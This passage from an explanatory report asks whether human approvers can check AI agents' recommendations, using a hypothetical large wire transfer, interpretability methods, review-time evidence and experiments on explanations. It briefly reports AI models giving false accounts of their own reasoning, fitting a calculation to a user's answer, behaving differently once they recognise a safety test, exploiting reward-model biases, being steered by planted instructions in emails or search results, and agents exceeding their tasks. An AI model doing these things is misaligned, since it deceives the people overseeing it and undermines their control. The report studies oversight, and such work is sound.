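2. They correct the replacement for the prompt under study. Left to itself, the best replacement for a small test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So the researchers add back whatever it gets wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they copy the original model's attention. The output now matches exactly.
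3. They draw a graph for one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, much as the four items add up to the credit score.
4. A program removes the least important nodes. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.
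5. People label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.
6. The researchers return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the replacement may reach the same output in a different way than the original model does. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a replacement with 30 million features. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is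 good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards naming the capital, though the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

A medical example is closer to a recommendation. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active in the model. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders it had also represented. A doctor could use that account, but this was a textbook case, and Lindsey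 and colleagues warn against taking it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

With the addition example, researchers can directly compare a model's computation with the model's own description of it. Asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. The graph had two main routes to that answer. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other used only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to "ends in 5". Together, the two routes gave 95.

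Interventions showed that this account is good but not exact. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school, but nothing in the graph matched those steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

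The schoolbook account is a false description of what the model did, but it proves that the answer is 95, and a controller checking the total needs only that proof. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will add correctly next time needs to know about the two routes instead.

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a calculation that it could not do internally, along with an answer that a user claimed to have found by hand. The graph indicated that the model worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate figure that would lead to it, then presented that figure as the result of its own calculation. An agent reconciling invoices with a total in a supplier's email could conceivably do the same.

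### How much a graph leaves out

The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the result for prompts of only tens of words. The controller has 15 minutes to decide, and Agent-recon-7 may have read thousands of words before it proposed the wire.

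The method also can't show why the model attended to one part of the text and not another, because it copies the original model's attention without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph indicated that the model answered "B" because B was marked as the correct option, but the graph omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

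The same problem is likely to arise with the wire. To propose a new account, the agent has to copy an account number from an email. A graph for the digits would probably show that they came from the email, which a text search could also show. Why the agent took the number from the email rather than the contract is a question about attention, which these graphs explain least well.

Unusual text is another weak point. The researchers tried a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal. An attacker might hide an email's effect just by formatting the email strangely.

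The labels also depend on human judgement. Even for addition, an unusually clear subject, the researchers mislabelled some features at first. For example, they mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one for "the sum ends in 5". They sometimes started from labels that a program had written, but generally found human labels more reliable. Features for "trusted supplier" or "urgent request" would be much harder to label correctly.

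### Reading concepts as words

This was the position in early 2025. Two months after the papers, Anthropic released software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Outside engineers could then draw the graphs themselves, but they still had to interpret them.

A newer method avoids much of the labelling. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. At each layer and token, a model holds a long list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$, which later layers update until the final layer's version determines the next token. The lens measures how a small change to the numbers at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer at the same token or a later one, and averages this over a thousand varied prompts:

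$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

To read a layer, the researchers multiply its numbers by $J_\ell$, skip the remaining layers, and apply the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into scores for words. The highest-scoring words form a short list of those the model is disposed to use, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, not just what it is about to write next.

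In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers, but the lens returned words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. In another, the model read internet search results that contained planted instructions, and the lens indicated that the model had recognised them as an attack. The second test is directly relevant to the wire, because the controller would want to know if agent-recon-7's model registered "fake" while reading the supplier's email and then proposed the payment anyway.

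The lens is more practical than a graph. An engineer calculates $J_\ell$ once for each layer, and applying the lens to a new prompt then takes little more than a multiplication. Each result is labeled with a word. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The method returns a list of words rather than a chain of steps. If "fake" appears beside an email, a reader can't tell whether the model meant the email, the sender or a product named in the text, or whether the thought affected the proposal. Researchers can test for an effect by removing or swapping the corresponding directions in the model and running it again. In some safety tests, they found words such as "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test as a test. When they removed the corresponding directions, the model showed harmful behaviour that it hadn't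 shown before.

The paper calls the lens an imperfect tool. It works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions cover some longer phrases. Its results from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Training can also change which words appear. After the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted, words such as "honest" appeared even when nobody had interrupted it. The model's behaviour in those contexts also improved, so the words were connected to what it did. But a company that relied on an alarm for particular words would have to retest it whenever the provider updated the model.

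### What could reach the controller

No published method comes close to showing the controller the full mechanism behind a language model's proposal to pay $2,400,000, let alone within 15 minutes, whereas a scorecard's full mechanism can fit on one screen.

A warning about one influence is more realistic, and it could come from the lens or from a feature that engineers have learned to recognise. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 proposals result from planted instructions, and that an alarm catches 70% of these but also goes off for 3% of the rest. It would flag 434 proposals, of which 140, or about a third, would be bad. Among the proposals it didn't flag, 0.6% would be bad, down from 2%. The alarm would be well worth having, because the controller could hold every flagged payment until someone had phoned the supplier. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones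 on its own payment proposals, including some written to evade the alarm.

Engineers would have to choose carefully which signal sets off an alarm. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that its makers had deliberately trained to score well under a flawed scoring system, which rewarded, among other things, recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". A feature for the scoring system's biases contributed to this answer, and when the researchers suppressed that feature and related ones, the model recommended vegetables. But the feature was active in all 100 conversations they tried, regardless of subject. An alarm based on its activity would go off for every recommendation, and only the intervention showed that the feature had affected the soup recommendation.

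The least demanding useful test is to rerun the agent with one document removed each time and tell the controller which removals change the proposal. The approval system could do this automatically. With 12 documents and five runs of each version to allow for chance, it would need 60 extra runs, which it could do in parallel while the request waits. Like the hint test, this test works with hosted models, because it doesn't require looking inside the model. A fraudster could defeat it by sending the new bank details in two separate emails, because the agent would still see them in one when the other was removed. Removing documents in pairs as well would catch this, but would add 66 versions to run. The controller would see a line such as "The payee changes if the email of 4 June is left out", which is short, testable and more useful to them than a graph.

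A specialist's report can go deeper, but it takes hours or days and requires access to the model's weights. For a hosted model, the specialist must work for the provider or get access from it. The controller would also have to take the findings largely on trust, since few controllers could check the labels on a graph, and a cryptographic proof that the analysis software ran correctly would not show that the labels were right. Such a report makes more sense after a bad payment, or before the company lets the agent handle new beneficiaries, when the finding that the agent accepts a sender's name as identification would affect every future payment.

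## Whether a person can evaluate the reasoning in the time available

Suppose the wire transfer request includes the agent's full reasoning, the documents it read and a line identifying the email that changed the payee. The controller still has to work through all of this before the request expires at 17:36.

### A time budget for the wire

An adult can plausibly read plain prose at 238 words a minute. At that pace, a controller who starts at once and does nothing else can read about 3,570 words in the 15-minute window. In the sample data, the controller signs after 3 minutes and 35 seconds, which is enough time to read about 850 words. A reasoning model that reconciles 40 invoices might well write 15,000 words, which would take 63 minutes to read.

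Reading is only the first step in evaluating a recommendation. An invented budget for the wire might look like this:

| Step | What the controller does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Goes through the payment details, a summary and the supplier's email, about 700 words | 3 |
| Understand | Works out what the payment is for and which claims it depends on | 2 |
| Check facts | Compares the invoice with the contract and rings the supplier | 9 |
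| Consider alternatives | Asks whether to pay the old account, pay part or wait | 2 |
| Decide | Signs or refuses | 1 |
| Total | | 17 |

This already exceeds the window by two minutes, and it assumes that the supplier answers the phone. Checking facts takes more than half the time, so an explanation saves the most time if it identifies the fact the controller needs to check. A longer explanation can easily take more time to read than it saves.

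The whole evaluation doesn't have to fit within the approval window, which is short so that nobody can use an old approval later. The company could send the documents in the morning and issue the request once the controller has finished reviewing them. The controller can also let the request lapse and ask for a new one. This may delay a wire by a day, but when a hospital is waiting to treat a patient, the delay can do harm.

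### More requests than reviewers

Most approvers have other requests waiting. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each hour and each takes $m$ minutes, $R$ reviewers can keep up only if

$$\frac{\lambda m}{60} < R$$

Twelve requests an hour at 17 minutes each take 3.4 hours of reviewing, so the company needs at least four reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than five minutes per request, which isn't enough for the fact-checking alone. At the sample's pace of 3 minutes and 35 seconds per request, the same work takes about 0.7 hours, and one reviewer can keep up. A manager who only looks at whether the queue clears can't tell whether four reviewers are checking the requests or one is approving them without time to check.

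Reviewers also need slack. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, requests arrive at random and vary widely in length. If the reviewer is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, m$$

A reviewer who gets four requests an hour and spends an average of 12 minutes on each is busy 80% of the time, and requests wait an average of 48 minutes. If requests expired after 15 minutes, many would lapse before anyone opened them. The company can hire more reviewers or send them fewer requests. If it does neither, reviewers will probably spend less time on each case, even though no one decided they should.

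### Claim denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. PxDx was a matching program, much simpler than today's AI agents, but the doctors were in the same position as an approver.

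Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would be about five years of work at five minutes per claim.

The figures come from internal documents, including a spreadsheet of each doctor's cases, and former employees explained how the system worked. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims in masse without reading them* "categorically" disagreed with the account. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's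 detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna's health plans later sued in California.

Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx cases. He said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. On his account, the medical judgement went into the list, and signing a denial only applied it. That could be reasonable for a test that is never appropriate for a given diagnosis, but it fails when the test is appropriate for some patients with that diagnosis and not others.

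Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though it is hard to see how van Terheyden could have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second refusal suggests that a separate review doesn't help much if the reviewer asks the wrong question.

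Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so its doctors would seldom have found out which of their denials were wrong.

Other reviews at Cigna took longer but were still short. A later ProPublica report, reposted by the doctors' organisation PNHP, describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, which is enough time to read about 950 words. Some medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

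### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the account excerpted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or what intelligence the choice was based on. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Another article in +972 Magazine says officers did this even though they knew the system misidentified people.

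The army disputes this. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Both accounts could be true, because the army described its rules and the sources described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant". The evidence is weaker than in Cigna's case because anonymous officers estimated the 20 seconds, while Cigna's figure comes from company records.

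If the sources are right, the officers checked that the target was male. That check catches a woman marked by mistake, but not one man mistaken for another. A brief review can therefore catch one kind of error and miss a more common one, and the time it takes doesn't show which errors it can catch.

### Experiments with time limits

Reports like these can't show what the same people would have decided with more time. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this with 47 people recruited online, who predicted whether students would pass a class using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They practised on 15 cases first and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

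With 10 seconds per case, participants disagreed with the planted errors 48% of the time. With 25 seconds, they disagreed 67% of the time, so they still accepted a third of the errors. They disagreed with the other cases only about 10% of the time under either limit, so the extra time seems to have helped them find errors rather than just making them disagree more often. However, the sample was small, and the effect of each extra second could be close to zero.

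*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. In an experiment with 316 people, only some saw a timer. The table gives the averages, with half marks for a second-best answer.

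| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

For people who saw the advice first, the timer nearly halved the time per puzzle and lowered their accuracy by only three points, because the AI's advice was usually good. But with the timer, they followed wrong or second-best advice much more often. A company that tracked only average accuracy would probably conclude that rushing was harmless, even though an approver is there mainly to catch bad recommendations. If the same rates held for 1,000 payment proposals of which 50 were bad, the approver would approve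 about 30 of the bad ones under time pressure instead of about 20, and overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in reliance on poor advice under time pressure (51% without a timer, 56% with one). Each person alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and people who had just been timed kept up much the same pace in the untimed blocks. That might explain the weak result. If the same happens at work, a controller who spends the morning on a rushed queue may also rush the $2,400,000 wire that arrives in a quiet hour at the end of the day.

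Wrong AI advice can mislead trained experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct initial assessment after receiving wrong advice. This wasn't more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

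The wider literature is mixed. Both papers cite studies in which people under time pressure relied on automated advice less, and a hurried approver who distrusts an agent may refuse. The experiments also lasted only seconds per case, and participants had all the evidence in front of them. None could phone a supplier, which is the step a hurried controller is most likely to skip.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

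Software companies keep detailed records of approvals, so they offer some of the best evidence on what happens when AI produces more than people can check. A programmer proposes a change to the code as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

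After ten months, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

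The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for detailed review, although a reviewer can read a change closely and have no comments.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. A sceptic about human review could cite this as evidence of no obvious harm. Either the lost reviews had been catching few problems, the automated reviewers caught those problems instead, or the damage had yet to appear. He and colleagues can't rule out the last possibility because their measures miss undetected defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Their data also come from a single company with unlimited budgets for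 AI tools.

Other evidence confirms that review is getting thinner, but not that AI-written code always gets less of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, much as they had before agentic tools. The rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared once the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of code, so reviewers short of time may well be giving less attention to code written without AI too.

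### Approval fatigue

Coding agents also ask for permission before some actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

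Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A long series of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than growing trust. If a company uses those approvals to justify giving the agent more freedom, it could be mistaking its staff's fatigue for evidence of the agent's quality.

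One way to give reviewers more time per request is to have the AI ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent needs 84% fewer prompts when it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its mistakes can do little damage. For a reviewer who gets 60 requests an hour, the same reduction would raise the time for each from one minute to just over six. But the sandbox has to be configured correctly, and a wire transfer can't happen inside one because the money leaves the company.

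Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote standing rules on what their agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. In this group, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and participants had approved 133 of them. They saw fewer prompts for such actions than the other groups but approved a larger share, so fatigue is a poor explanation. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous.

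Some products offer a second AI model to approve actions in the user's place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that this is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little control over it. Using a second model saves time, but somebody has to find out how often it is right.

### When a quick decision is a considered one

At 238 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds and about 80 in 20 seconds. No doctor read a patient's file in the average time that Cigna recorded. But speed alone doesn't show that nobody exercised judgement. That conclusion also requires that the decision depended on evidence the approver had not already assessed, and that assessing it takes longer than the approver spent.

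The first premise can fail in ordinary circumstances. If the controller phoned the supplier at 15:00 and read the contract after lunch, 3 minutes and 35 seconds is ample time to confirm that the amount and account on the screen match what they expect. The approval record would not show whether the controller had made these earlier checks or knew anything about the supplier.

Experts can sometimes judge a case quickly because they recognise it as familiar. A controller who has approved the same office rent every month for six years can see at a glance that this month's figure has an extra zero. Recognising errors this way requires experience with many similar cases and feedback on how they turned out. Cigna's doctors had plenty of cases but little feedback. A controller approving a payment to a new beneficiary has no past cases or feedback for that beneficiary to draw on.

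People who are short of time also use shortcuts, some of them sensible. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Passing a good test is evidence that code is correct, but a plan is weaker evidence of what an agent will do, since the agent can depart from it.

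For Cigna, Muney's own description supports both premises. For the Israeli officers, the sources support both, but the army's statement contradicts the first. The sample data for the wire doesn't settle either premise.

A slow approval is no better evidence of careful review than a fast one, because a request can sit open while the approver answers email. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described staying active in a session with an AI without thinking about the content, and some didn't notice at the time that their attention had lapsed. Asking approvers whether they reviewed a case properly is therefore of limited use. Their confidence is also a poor guide, because the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied on the AI more when they were more confident in their AI-assisted answers.

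### Telling judgement from automatic approval

The most direct test is to add known bad proposals to the queue, while making sure that none of them can take effect. Rastogi and colleagues measured their participants' judgement this way. If the controller catches 24 out of 30, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%.

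The company must also count how many good proposals the controller refuses, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted error. The planted cases should include forgeries as well as honest mistakes, since a good catch rate for one is weak evidence about the other. If the errors are too frequent or too obvious, approvers may stop trusting the agent and behave differently from usual, which is why Rastogi and colleagues planted only eight errors.

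Review time is useful evidence if the company looks at how it varies between cases. A controller who spends 30 seconds on the monthly rent and 20 minutes on a new beneficiary is probably responding to the case, while one who spends three and a half minutes on both may not be. Someone who signs 50 denials with one click can't have given some of them more attention than others at that stage. But variation is weaker evidence than a catch rate. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and still did worse on them.

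Schrock is right to be suspicious of a checkpoint that never refuses anything, but a very good agent would produce the same record. The company needs a separate estimate of how many proposals are bad. If 5% are bad and the controller would catch half of them, the chance of no refusals in 200 proposals is about 0.6%. A record with no refusals would then be strong evidence that the controller is not catching half. If only one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the same record is almost no evidence of how many bad proposals the controller would catch.

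A company can also test understanding directly, as the title of *Comprehension Audits* suggests. Shortly after some approvals, someone could ask the controller where the new account number came from and what would have been a reason to refuse. This takes a few minutes, so the company can do it only for a sample. It catches approvers who touched the key without reading, but a controller can answer both questions correctly without having made a phone call.

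These tests help only if approvers can act on what they find without being penalized. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that reviewers need the authority to stop a decision without a penalty, or nobody will use it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. A doctor who opened the files would have looked slow. Adding a catch rate to the scorecard would have given that doctor some credit for the time.

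## When an explanation helps an approver judge a recommendation

A company that adds known bad proposals to the queue can also use them to compare approval screens with and without an explanation. The better screen is the one on which approvers accept more good proposals and fewer bad ones. In many experiments of this kind, explanations have led people to accept more of both. The clearest exceptions are explanations that make a recommendation easier to check.

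### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented figures for 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. The first number in each cell is for approvers who see only the recommendation, and the second is for approvers who also see a persuasive explanation.

| | Approver accepts | Approver rejects |
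|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance: 70, then 74 | Underreliance: 10, then 6 |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance: 6, then 14 | Appropriate reliance: 14, then 6 |

With the explanation, approvers accept four more good recommendations but also eight more bad ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 84 to 80. A vendor might well present the rise in acceptance, from 76% to 88%, as a gain in trust.

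Even the count of correct decisions can mislead, because it weights both kinds of error equally. Refusing a good wire usually causes a day's delay, while accepting a fraudulent one can cost $2,400,000.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. Two identical loan applications can receive the same advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. On the four-cell definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person on the case at hand. That seems a fairer standard for a controller's conduct on one payment. The four cells are still useful for comparing two approval screens, because luck tends to even out over many cases.

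Rejecting bad advice also leaves the original problem unsolved. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, and two people who can always tell when it is right. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but the first ends up with 82% correct answers (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second with 55%. Similarly, a controller who rejects a payment to the wrong account still has to find the right one.

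### Explanations that increased agreement

Early experiments found that people given explained AI advice made better decisions than people working alone, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was more accurate than the people in the studies they reviewed, so anyone who simply agreed with it more would score higher. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI was right 87% of the time, so the most accurate policy would have been to let it decide alone.

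The researchers therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online, though many did not pass the screening questions. Each participant labeled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions like those in law school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the answer.

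On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate with an explanation added. The 89% was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone. On all three tasks, none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

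Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried giving the argument for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The confidence figure compared well partly because, for the reviews, the researchers had adjusted it to match the AI's real accuracy more closely. If an agent writes that it is 90% sure of a payment, the controller can't assume that figure is accurate unless somebody has compared the agent's past figures with the results.

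### Thinking before seeing the advice

Delaying the advice is one way to make people weigh an explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

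The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Help from the AI | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs, combined | 57% | 27% |

Wrong advice made people's decisions much worse, and the forcing designs, which made people think first, reversed a little under half of that harm. People using these designs did no better across all meals, which suggests that they also rejected some good advice. That tradeoff is probably acceptable for a controller who approves large wire transfers.

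The experiment shows that giving people the means to find an error is not enough. The AI made mistakes because it overlooked the main ingredient, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. People could have found the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but few did. The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the explanations, because nobody received the suggestion without one.

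Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chooses approval software based on which version its staff prefer could easily pick the one with which they catch fewer errors. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't.

*Graphionale* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answer a question, read the model's reasoning without its recommended answer, and then answer again. A controller has to see a wire to approve it, but the approval software could prompt the controller to look up the supplier's account in the company's own records before it displays the account that the agent proposes. The controller would then notice a changed account even without being suspicious.

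### Explanations that made checking cheaper

Buçinca and colleagues attribute overreliance to mental shortcuts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a choice people make when the benefit of checking the advice doesn't seem worth the effort. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it saves enough of that effort.

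They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The results fit the theory fairly well:

- In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice, since they could solve the maze themselves. Medium mazes showed no clear difference either. In large mazes, 50 squares by 50, the path reduced overreliance.
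- When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people relied on wrong advice more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- When the highlighting turned blue at the point where the path crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

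The highlighted and written paths contain the same information, so the difference must come from how much work it takes to use. A contract attached to a payment request is like the written path. If the controller needs to know whether payment depends on an inspection, a link to the right clause can cut the reading from half an hour to a minute.

But the mazes were a favourable test, because the explanation of a wrong answer always contained a visible flaw. An agent's argument for a bad payment may have no visible flaw. For example, "The supplier has changed banks and invoice 118 is due" reads the same whether the email about the bank is real or forged.

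### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experimental studies, most of which used older kinds of AI. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{better alone}}}{s}$$

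Here $s$ is the standard deviation, and a small correction applies when there are few participants. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. Working together improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

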